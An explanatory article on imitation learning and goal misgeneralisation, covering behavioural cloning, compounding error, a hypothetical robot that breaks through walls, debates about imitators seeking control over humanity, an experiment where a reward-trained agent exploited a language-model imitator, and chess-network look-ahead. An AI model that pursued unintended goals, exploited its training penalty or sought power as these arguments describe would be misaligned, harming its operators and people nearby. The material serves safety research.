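# How an AI trained to imitate people can seem to pursue a goal in a new environment

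## Imitation training, goals and unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning trains a model to do a task using examples from a person or program that can already do it. Engineers record what the person or program did in many situations, then adjust the model until it outputs the same actions in the same situations. Self-driving cars, robot arms and language models are all trained partly this way. The method doesn't specify what the actions were for. But people mostly act to achieve some result, so a model that predicts their actions well may contain something that works like the reasoning behind them. Nobody would notice this in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the model may keep acting skilfully towards a result nobody asked for, and so appear to pursue a goal.

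### Fitting a policy to demonstrations

Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what a system observes and returns what the system does. Researchers write the policy as π(a|s), the probability that the system takes action a in situation, or state, s. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour supplies the training data. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", although the method doesn't require expertise.

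The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace back to the late 1980s. It treats each recorded moment as a question with a known answer: in this state, the demonstrator did that. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where D is the set of recorded pairs of state and action. A policy scores well if it gives high probability to what the demonstrator actually did, and a confident wrong prediction costs it a great deal.

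*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the formula by finding the policy that makes the recorded runs most likely. The probability of a run is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action and the probability that the world then moves to the next state. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The terms for the first state and the world's movements don't depend on the policy, so they drop out, leaving a score that depends only on how likely the policy is to take the recorded actions, not on whether those actions led to good outcomes.

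Suppose the demonstrator turned left on eight of ten recorded visits to a junction. The best-scoring policy turns left there with probability 0.8. The formula doesn't constrain what the policy does at a junction the demonstrator never visited. A neural network will still produce an output there, which depends on how it generalises from the junctions in the data.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. No demonstrator is necessary, and the system can find methods that no person would use, whereas an imitator, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, is not in general meant to outdo its demonstrator. Imitation is attractive because it is faster, avoiding the thousands or millions of trial steps that reinforcement learning often needs. A third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer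 from the demonstrations what reward the demonstrator was pursuing, and then trains a policy on that reward. In behavioural cloning, engineers neither supply a goal nor try to infer one, so if the finished policy has anything like a goal, it arose because it helped to predict actions.

Developers often combine the methods, using behavioural cloning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations collected across many robots among the main sources of experience for current robot models, along with simulation and feedback from real attempts. Language models begin training in much the same way, except that they learn to predict the next word instead of the next movement.

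### How small errors grow

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. External changes often cause it, such as a new building, different weather or another body. Gao and colleagues observe that one robot arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. An imitator's own actions can also cause distribution shift, because each action affects the situation it faces next. For example, a policy that copies a careful driver may drift a little towards the verge. The careful driver never went there, so no recording shows how to steer back, and the next error is likely to be larger. Dean Pomerleau observed this effect in 1989, and it has appeared repeatedly in work on self-driving cars.

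Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a figure on the damage. Say a policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visited. Over a run of T steps one might expect about Tε errors. In the worst case the number grows with the square of the run's length instead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

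$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the total cost of a run, no single step costs more than one, and π* is the demonstrator's policy.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the run's length. If the policy has probability ε of making its first error at any given step, that error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the policy gets every step wrong from that step on, it makes T−t+1 errors in a run of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the naive estimate is 0.1 errors per run, while this calculation gives about five. For a run of 200 steps, it gives about nineteen.

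If mistakes are easy to recover from, total error can grow almost linearly with the length of the task, provided the training data cover the states that mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to collect such data. It runs the partly trained policy, asks the demonstrator what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains, repeating the process several times. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It does not solve the problem for tasks where one mistake ruins everything. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length, even if it can query the demonstrator.

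Imitation errors can grow faster in robots than in chess programs because a robot's actions, such as the force on a joint, are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. In the paper's simulation of one such system, sending no commands led to larger errors at first, but smaller errors in the end than every learned policy. Policies that commit to short sequences of actions had smaller errors, and the problem also eases if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. For discrete actions, such as chess moves or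 words, the error grows at most polynomially, and with the logarithmic score above, this growth can disappear in some settings.

Compounding error explains how a skilled imitator becomes clumsy, but it is less useful for explaining one that stays skilled and does the wrong thing. Some researchers blame imitation failures on shortcuts instead, where the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not the reason for it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this for systems whose actions affect their later inputs, and treats the supposed wrong cue as another case of drifting away from the training data. Either fault could make a car leave the road, and its path alone will not show which one did.

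### Three outcomes in a wet garden

Suppose engineers train a watering machine on recordings of a gardener during a dry June. Every evening the gardener goes to each bed, finds the soil dry and empties a can over it. By the end of the month the machine has learned to do the same well, but it rains for the first week of July.

In the rain, the machine might stop at each bed, register the wet soil and move on, as intended. If raindrops blur its camera, it might get stuck against the fence and pour its water over the path. This is a capability failure, because the machine has become incompetent. It might instead steer round the puddles, find every bed and empty a full can over each until the seedlings rot. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the machine still has its skills but uses them to wet every bed, when the engineers meant it to keep the plants alive.

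Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, draw this distinction informally and give a practical reason for it. If a policy predicts the effects of its possible actions and then scores the results, better predictions will tend to cure incompetence. But if the scoring is wrong, better predictions make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong result. A new camera would fix the machine at the fence, but it would help the other machine flood the beds more thoroughly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the possible harm also differs, since incompetence risks only accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

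The word "goal" is imprecise here. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of goal misgeneralisation and tests of whether behaviour is goal-directed, and some of the definitions don't require a system to have an inner desire or even an inner representation of the goal. In practice, it is also hard to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that outside the laboratory the first often brings the second with it, and that developers are unlikely to release a system that fails so visibly. It judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak at the time. The evidence has grown since, at least for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

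The machine can learn the wrong rule even if the gardener makes no mistakes. In a dry June, "water the dry beds", "water every bed" and "water whatever is in front of you at six o'clock" all produce the same actions, so the training formula gives them the same score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation, in which two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training arrives at depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some rules over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or offers more frequent feedback.

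More data of the same kind will not separate the three rules. A thousand more dry evenings would fit all of them, while a few wet ones might be enough to tell them apart. Accurate data are not enough by themselves either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which engineers train a model to predict whether computer code is correct, using only correct labels. The model may learn to predict correctness, or it may learn to predict what a human engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer.

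It helps to choose training situations in which the candidate rules disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests one way to find them, by concentrating training on situations where a policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result. In simple grid-worlds, this made reinforcement-learning agents more robust than varying the situations at random did, though the training did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

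### The demonstrator and the modelled agent

With imitation, some of the rules that fit the data are themselves models of a person. The modelled agent is the approximation of a gardener that training has built inside the network, and it can differ from the demonstrator, the real gardener. The real gardener puts the can down when the soil is wet, but the modelled one may keep watering, because the June demonstrations fit both a gardener who cares about plants and one who likes wet soil. The machine follows the modelled agent, so it may keep watering too. A comment in an online discussion, *why are we sure that ai will want something*, makes the same point with a robot that punches through walls to finish an obstacle course sooner.

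The AI researcher David Krueger set out the worry in a 2019 post, *imitation learning considered unsafe*. People make decisions partly by means-end reasoning, choosing actions for their predicted effects. A flexible model biased toward simple explanations should come to approximate that process, since a planner is a more compact account of someone's choices than a long table of them. The approximation will probably be inexact. For instance, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model may plan without that limit. Such a model could match the person on every recorded decision and then pursue a goal on a scale the person never would. Krueger said he was unsure how much this matters.

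Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think it matters little for advanced imitators. They are concerned with human extinction, a much larger harm than rotten seedlings, but their reply is relevant to the general argument. They say a system clever enough to be dangerous should be clever enough to tell human planning from ideal planning. It also has to account for all of its data, and a model that treats people as human in most contexts and as perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly cumbersome. If a slightly different explanation fits better, they expect training to move to it.

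This argument is persuasive when the training data contain the evidence. A vast record of human behaviour includes many examples of people stopping early, losing interest or settling for good enough, whereas the watering machine's data cover only one dry month. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the recordings contain any trace of the difference between the demonstrator and the modelled agent. That has to be settled case by case, by asking what the developers trained and on whose behaviour, what changed between training and use, which abilities survived the change, and what the behaviour then seemed to aim at.

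## The robot that breaks through walls

The wall-breaking robot comes from Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment and described it in an online discussion that began on 16 September 2022. The person who started the discussion asked why an AI would "want" anything. They already accepted that AI would overtake people at reasoning, and that a system told to do something drastic could do a lot of harm by accident, but they didn't see why a system would have any drive to achieve things that nobody had pushed it towards.

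Steiner thought somebody probably would push it, because people want AI to do clever things in the real world. OpenAI had already done so with InstructGPT, a language model that it trained first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning on people's judgements of its answers. The second stage strengthened outputs for their effect on those people. But Steiner also saw some sense in the worry that wants could arise without such a push, and used the robot to explain how.

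### From prediction to a broken wall

Engineers want a robot to get through an obstacle course, perhaps to map a construction site. To keep it a mere tool, they train a model on the whole range of human performance at the task, including slow and clumsy attempts, and then have the robot act as people do when they do well. They never score the robot's maps. Steiner describes this as more expensive than direct feedback on the maps, but safer.

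In training, the model only has to predict what people do. People who are good at obstacle courses mostly choose each step by where it leads, so a model that predicts them in detail may come to represent someone who has a finish line in mind and compares ways of reaching it. To predict the person's next step, the model needs the result of that comparison, not just the fact that the person is making one, so it has to make the comparison itself.

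On the training course this causes no trouble, because the person and the model choose the same route. When the engineers move the robot to a site with walls thin enough to break, the model has one more route to compare. If the modelled agent cares only about arriving soon, its best route goes through the wall. The robot follows that route and looks determined to finish, although the engineers never rewarded it for finishing. Steiner calls this an "internal push", or a push from the data.

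The questioner understood why such a system would simulate walking the course, but not why it would actually walk the robot through it without being asked. Steiner replied that the claim was nearly the opposite. Someone switches the robot on to do a job, and it does something other than what they intended.

The argument has gaps. A network might predict people well with habits such as "head for the widest opening", which do not involve comparing routes and would not lead it to break the wall. Networks trained to predict a chess program's moves provide some evidence that copying a planner can produce planning, but predicting people on an obstacle course may not require planning. Even a model that compares routes will break the wall only if the agent it models puts little weight on damage. Steiner shows how the behaviour could arise but does not estimate how likely it is.

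### Asking for a good run

The engineers' instruction to act as people act when they do well has a precise form. An ordinary imitator's policy, π(a|s), depends only on the state. The selected version also depends on a desired return R, which is the total reward still to come in the run. On a timed course, each step might cost one point, so a person who will finish in 12 more steps has a return of −12. By Bayes' rule,

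$$\pi(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a')}$$

where P(R|s,a) is the chance that a demonstrator who took action a in that state went on to achieve R.

Suppose 100 people reach a fork. Eighty go left, and eight of them finish in good time. Twenty go right, and ten of them do. A plain imitator goes right with probability 0.2, while one that acts as the successful people did goes right with probability 10/18, or about 0.56. Selecting for success nearly triples the probability of going right, even though nobody has labelled the right-hand path as better.

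*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a working system. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded runs in which each moment consists of the return still to come, the state and the action. The network learns to predict the action from the return and the state. An engineer then supplies a starting state and a target return, the network produces an action, and the program subtracts the reward that action earned from the target before the next step. A robot with a target of −12 takes a step, loses a point and continues with a target of −11. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each new action depends on the rewards and states met so far, so the network doesn't commit to a complete plan at the start.

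In an example that is almost an obstacle course, Chen and colleagues recorded random walks on a small network of points joined by arrows, with a penalty of one for each step spent away from the goal. They then had the trained model generate the highest return it could from each point, and the matching actions. It produced shortest paths, although none of the walks had been aimed at the goal. This complicates Steiner's account, because selecting a robot for speed can be enough to make it look purposeful, even if nobody in its data had a purpose.

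Selection helps most when the data mix good and bad runs. In one test, the data came from a half-trained agent's practice at controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On a scale where an expert scores 100, plain behavioural cloning scored 27.6 and the Decision Transformer scored 82.7. Cloning only the best runs in a dataset often worked about as well as conditioning on a high return, though engineers would have to try several cut-offs to find the right one. The transformer doesn't seem essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much smaller and simpler network that matches the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated walking and running tasks when given the same kind of target.

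With a low target, the network may reproduce mediocre runs. A high target works reliably only if the data contain runs that achieved it from the same starting point, a requirement that *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) calls "trajectory coverage". If an engineer asks for far more than any demonstrator achieved, the network has to extrapolate, and nothing in training constrains how. Chen and colleagues found that such requests sometimes worked anyway.

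Another difficulty is that people can do well by luck. Suppose one in ten people who try a loose plank cross the course in five steps, while the other nine fall in the mud and need 40. The open route always takes 12. Every five-step run in the data used the plank, so a robot asked for five steps will use it every time and average 36.5 steps. The survey describes the general problem as selecting actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average. The robot would look reckless even if nobody in the data was, because the request for five steps leads it to choose the plank.

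### Three rules for one course

The wall raises a different problem. In training it is solid concrete, so the people in the data had no chance to break it. Suppose the open route through the course takes 12 steps and a straight line through the wall would take seven. Everyone in training takes the open route, and at least three rules predict this perfectly. Their predictions differ only when the concrete is replaced with plasterboard.

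| Rule | Solid wall | Breakable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Be quick | Open route, 12 steps | Through the wall, 7 steps |
| Be quick without damage | Open route, 12 steps | Open route, 12 steps |
| Repeat the route | Open route, 12 steps | Open route, 12 steps |

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate rule is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was before any data) multiplied by the probability it gave to the recorded actions. All three rules give those actions the same probability, however many times people run the course. Only the priors can therefore favor one rule over another, and a learner that prefers simple rules will tend to choose whichever is simplest for it. Experiments on game agents show that this kind of ambiguity can have real effects.

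It isn't obvious which rule that would be. A neural network doesn't store rules in English, so "be quick" isn't necessarily easier for it to learn than "be quick without damage", even though the phrase is shorter. If the course never changes, a fixed sequence of movements may be easiest to learn. If the training courses vary, that sequence fails, and the network becomes more likely to learn a rule about speed. So an engineer who varies the layout to make the robot more adaptable may also be removing one of the rules that would have kept it from breaking through the wall.

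To put numbers on the preference for simplicity, one can halve a rule's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If "without damage" costs ten bits, "be quick" starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. Now add a single demonstration in which the wall would break and the person walks round it anyway, giving up a saving of five steps. Suppose people choose between routes with probability proportional to exp(−cost), so that cheap routes are likely but people sometimes take a worse one. Under "be quick" the cost is just the number of steps, and the probability of walking round is

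$$\frac{e^{-12}}{e^{-12}+e^{-7}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{5}}\approx 0.007$$

If the careful rule adds a penalty of 20 for breaking a wall, it gives the same choice a probability of almost one. The demonstration therefore favours the careful rule by about 149 to one. With a ten-bit disadvantage, the careful rule would still be behind "be quick" by about seven to one, but a second demonstration of the same kind would put it ahead by about 22 to one.

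These figures depend heavily on how consistent the learner assumes people are. If it assumes they choose with probability proportional to exp(−cost/5), walking round the wall has a probability of 0.27 under "be quick", and a single demonstration favours the careful rule by less than four to one. Under a model in which people often make mistakes, the detour can be explained as one. The person may also have walked round for some other reason, such as not noticing that the wall was weak or being afraid of getting hurt. The demonstration is strong evidence against a rule of pure speed, but it is consistent with several other rules, some of which would allow a robot with a steel arm to go straight through the wall.

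Selecting for good performance can also keep the network from learning that people leave the wall alone. The person who walked around it took 12 steps, so engineers who train only on the fastest runs may discard that recording. If they condition on the return instead, they keep the recording but label it as a 12-step run. The network can then learn that people leave the wall alone on their way to a 12-step finish. It learns little about what people would do on their way to a seven-step finish, which is what engineers will ask for when they want a fast run.

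The same thing can happen with data from demonstrators who really do break through walls. If one demonstrator in a hundred kicks through the plasterboard and finishes in seven steps, a plain imitator will do so about one time in a hundred. An imitator conditioned on finishing in seven steps will do it every time, accurately copying the demonstrator the engineers would least want it to copy.

### Earlier arguments about copying planners

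An argument similar to Steiner's came up in a 2019 exchange on another forum. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had offered imitation learning as a way to build an agent that acts in the world without being goal-directed. A reader objected that an imitator of a goal-directed person seems to need the same kind of computation as that person to predict what they would do in a new situation. An imitator that can't do that computation won't generalise, and would be more like a tool than an agent.

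Shah replied that an imitator would be goal-directed only to the extent that people are, which he thought was enough to support the original claim. Another participant added that a more capable person gets better at achieving their own aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only get better at copying the person as they were. On this view, a more capable imitator would also be better at noticing that people don't go through walls.

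Shah then suggested that an assistant which switches from X to Y whenever its owner does isn't really directed at X. The objector pointed out that this describes a system that keeps learning from its owner. If engineers train a network while the owner pursues X and then stop training it, the network will probably continue to pursue X. Shah agreed, and said he had been thinking of a system that keeps learning. Steiner's example is persuasive mainly when training has ended before the robot meets a weak wall.

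Shah also considered an imitator that finds a resource its demonstrator never encountered. A good imitator might take it if it was confident that the demonstrator would, and otherwise try to find out. An imitator built with the methods of the time would extrapolate somehow, and might acquire the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody else could have it. The wall poses the same problem, and Steiner picked one possible extrapolation.

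David Krueger's January 2019 post *imitation learning considered unsafe* suggests that the copy may go wrong in a particular direction, by planning without the person's limits. The limits in Krueger's example are how many steps ahead the person plans and the point beyond which more of a good thing stops mattering to them.

The robot might break through the wall simply because it plans further ahead than the people it imitates. Suppose kicking the wall open takes four steps and reaching the finish takes three more, while walking round takes 12. A person who looks only three steps ahead sees a lot of kicking and no progress, so they walk round even if they have no particular concern for walls. If the robot models that person as an agent without this limit, it will predict the seven-step route through the wall and take it. The limit might never show in the training data, if the route that looked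 best three steps ahead was also the best overall.

Krueger listed several reasons why the problem might not arise. Small mistakes in the approximation may be harmless, and developers could restrict the model to forms that can't represent planning. The person may also have information about the context that the model lacks, in which case the model may arrive at a very different solution. That could make the problem either less or more likely. For example, a builder may avoid a wall because of the wiring behind it, but to a robot that can't detect the wiring, the builder would seem to simply prefer the longer route.

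In a later exchange, Krueger said the main concern was that the model might plan better than a person, since an unlimited planner may be simpler to describe than a human one. A critic answered that the data would rule out such hypotheses at once, because an unlimited planner would have been seizing power all along and the people in the data weren't. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was, because neural networks don't weigh hypotheses as neatly as the critic supposed. They may learn in jumps, learning to plan first and only later picking up the limits and bad habits of human planning. The period in between would be dangerous.

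More training should end that period if the data show the limits. The concrete course doesn't show them, so the period might never end there.

### Cohen and Hutter's objections

Cohen and Hutter give the most thorough reply to these arguments, answering six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept everyone's death. Taking control and letting humanity die out would therefore make an imitator easy to tell apart from any real person, which all of its training pushes it to avoid.

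Cohen and Hutter call their version of Krueger's worry the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. According to this argument, "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will sometimes explain what people did as the best possible way of achieving X. In a similar context it will then do the best possible thing, which for most goals means gaining control over humanity first. Cohen and Hutter object that a capable system should be able to tell human plans from ideal ones. They also object that the argument uses "competence" in two senses. When the imitator learns, it means sensible, good-quality work, which people do produce, but when the imitator acts, it means seizing every available resource to make sure of success, which no person has ever done in any context. Finally, they doubt that anyone could accidentally build a dataset of ideal plans, since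 people can't in general recognise them.

This argument is convincing about taking over the world but less so about the obstacle course, where the best route and the ordinary human route are the same 12 steps. "Be quick" is a rule that people in a hurry follow, not a superhuman standard of planning, and nothing in the recordings contradicts it. The point that a model must also account for the rest of its data doesn't help here, because a robot trained only on obstacle courses has no wider record of human life to be consistent with.

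The Rational Subroutine Argument is closer to Steiner's argument. Cohen and Hutter take it from a 2023 remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must be able to do means-end reasoning somewhere inside it. The fear is that this inner reasoner will work out that control over people would serve its ends, and then seek that control. Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people requires only human means-end reasoning, which is a bit lazy and nothing like the ideal sort.

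They consider another mistake more basic. A reasoning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what they do, and it returns a plan. In their example, the plan is to get computers manufactured by typing emails and using a bank account. Working out the right keystrokes doesn't manufacture anything unless something sends the emails, and the argument never shows that the imitator would send them. The questioner in Steiner's discussion had much the same doubt.

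The robot's engineers, though, supplied the missing connection by building a machine that predicts the next movement of a person crossing the course and then makes that movement. If the robot predicts by working out a plan, it carries out that plan one step at a time in normal operation. No subroutine needs to take over the system or have its own goals. Cohen and Hutter's objection works against a hidden planner that escapes from its task, but not against Steiner's robot, which carries out the plan by doing its task.

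Their main argument is also much weaker when the harm is small, because it relies on nobody ever having done the thing in question. Firefighters and builders break walls as part of their work, and other people do it in anger. Seeing a robot kick through plasterboard is therefore not enough to conclude that it is a bad imitation of a human. A faithful imitation of a careful person would leave the wall standing, so the robot's behaviour depends heavily on whom the engineers recorded and which of those people they asked it to imitate.

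One critic of the paper questioned the argument even for extinction, because there are no data on what people would do if they suddenly gained the power to dominate everyone else. The fact that no one has done it is therefore weak evidence about what an imitator would do with that power. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, because it was unlikely to produce such powers. Similarly, in the wall problem, people's behaviour around concrete is weak evidence about what they would do if concrete were as soft as cardboard.

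### What a novel wall leaves open

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and a colleague, 2024) helps to show how an imitator's uncertainty can become dangerous once something selects for high performance. It examines a common way of training language models, in which developers start with a model that predicts human text, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictions. They hope that whatever people would never do will stay very unlikely.

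The weakness is that a good predictor can still give some probability to actions people would never take. The logarithmic score used in behavioural cloning barely discourages this. Giving an action a probability of one in a thousand lowers the model's score by 0.001 points if the demonstrator doesn't take it, and by 6.9 if the demonstrator does. In a new situation, a well-calibrated predictor should give such actions even more probability, because the training data doesn't show what the demonstrator would do there.

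Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to shorter ones. For any hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, there is a second that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, such as a wall giving way, and predicts reward-seeking from then on. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the second hypothesis has less weight only because its description is longer. If the addition takes Δ bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight, which for ten bits is about one part in a thousand.

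An agent trained for reward can then wait for the event and follow the twin while incurring only a modest penalty for departing from the imitator. More data helps because it leaves fewer simple surprises, so the next one takes longer to describe. But the paper proves that the description length of the simplest remaining surprise grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Similarly, self-driving cars in practice keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

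The theorem concerns an ideal that no real network reaches. To test whether it matters in practice, the researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the imitator and trained an agent for reward with a penalty for departing from it. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment doesn't establish whether strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, and their larger argument depends on this being true.

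Conditioning on a high return is different from reinforcement learning, but the formula for it shows that it can draw on the same leftover probability. Suppose the robot reaches a plasterboard wall and its model gives a probability of 0.001 to a person breaking through. If someone did, the model expects a finish within seven steps nine times in ten. It gives the open route a one in ten thousand chance of the same result. An engineer who asks for seven steps or fewer gets

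$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.0001}\approx 0.90$$

The robot breaks the wall nine times in ten, even though its model assigns a very low probability to people doing so. People on the open route finish in 12 steps or fewer half the time. If the engineer asks for that instead and changes nothing else, the probability of a broken wall is about 0.002.

Steiner reached a similar conclusion about language models in December 2022, in the post *take 13 rlhf bad conditioning good*. If a developer labels text with human ratings and asks for a high rating that people still regularly achieve, the output should exploit the raters' weaknesses less than text optimised for the highest possible rating. The exploitation grows as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Steiner attributed it to the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them, and was less sure how useful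 this kind of conditioning would be for systems that act in the physical world.

Asking for ordinary performance means the engineers give up some speed, and it can't help if the model already gives the wall-breaking route a high probability, as it would after learning "be quick". For that case, Cohen and colleagues recommend a different kind of imitator, which asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain what the demonstrator would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had developed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for settings where one mistake can change everything that follows. Nobody can run the ideal version, because the calculation is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no way to test it experimentally. On the obstacle course, such a robot would have to detect that "be quick" and "be quick without damage" now lead to different routes, and stop in front of the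 plasterboard until a person showed it which way to go.

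## Chess networks trained to predict a planner's moves

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network learns partly by predicting which moves the search will favour. This makes it a good test of the step from predicting a planner to planning in the wall-breaking argument. The search certainly plans, and researchers can examine the network to see whether it does too.

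### What the network copies

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, a chess program from 2017. Its network has two outputs: the policy, which gives a probability to each legal move, and the value, which estimates how the game will end. During a game, Leela also runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves and the sequences of replies to them, using the value output to judge the resulting positions. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to good positions. Leela then plays the most visited move.

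The visits also serve as training data. If the search visits one move 480 times out of 600, a second 90 times and a third 30 times, the policy's targets are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Writing N(a) for the visits to move a, training minimises

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Apart from the minus sign, this is the behavioural-cloning score, with shares of search visits in place of a single recorded action. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the same aim for AlphaZero, making the policy as similar as possible to the search probabilities. The formula doesn't reward the policy for winning.

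The overall procedure is still reinforcement learning. The program plays against itself, the value output learns from the results, and a better network improves the search, which the network then copies. But the networks in the studies below were closer to ordinary imitators. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, note that the developers of the network they studied trained it by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a newer Leela network in much the same way, on a fixed set of games in which an older network had searched 600 positions per move.

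However, the network was trained to predict who won as well as to imitate the planner. The policy and value outputs share most of the network, so some of what it learned came from predicting the result. If it looks ahead, that could be because looking ahead helps it predict the planner's moves, the result or both.

The network has 15 layers and processes the board once, so it can't repeat the planner's search, which evaluates hundreds of positions. It might recognise patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or work out some of the moves that would follow internally.

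### Traces of a future move

Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the policy network alone. A slightly smaller version had reached a rating above 2,600 on Lichess, an online chess site, far above most amateurs' ratings. At every layer, the network gives each of the 64 squares its own internal numbers, called activations. The researchers guessed that information about a future move would be in the activations for the square where the piece lands.

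In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chose the knight move without looking ahead, there would be little reason for h4 to matter more than most other squares.

The researchers used activation patching to measure how much a square matters to Leela's choice of move. They made a second version of the board with one small change, such as a missing pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They ran Leela on both boards, then repeated the original run with the activations of one square at one layer copied in from the altered board. If Leela then gave the winning move a lower probability, it had been using information stored at that square. Many changes would affect even a crude rule of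 thumb, so the researchers selected ones that altered Leela's choice but barely affected a much weaker network.

Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

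They also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, the direction needed for a later move to affect the current choice. Setting that one link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and seem to help work out what a piece could do after landing. When the researchers blocked the heads matching the third move's piece from carrying information out of that move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

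Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to read a fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it scores each square y as a possible landing square for the third:

$$\text{score}(y)=h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_1+c$$

Here h_y is the activations on square y, h₁ is the activations on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from. The probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a copy of Leela with random weights, so its accuracy depends partly on what Leela learned in training. The patching and the blocked links show that Leela uses this information, which the probe alone can't show because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

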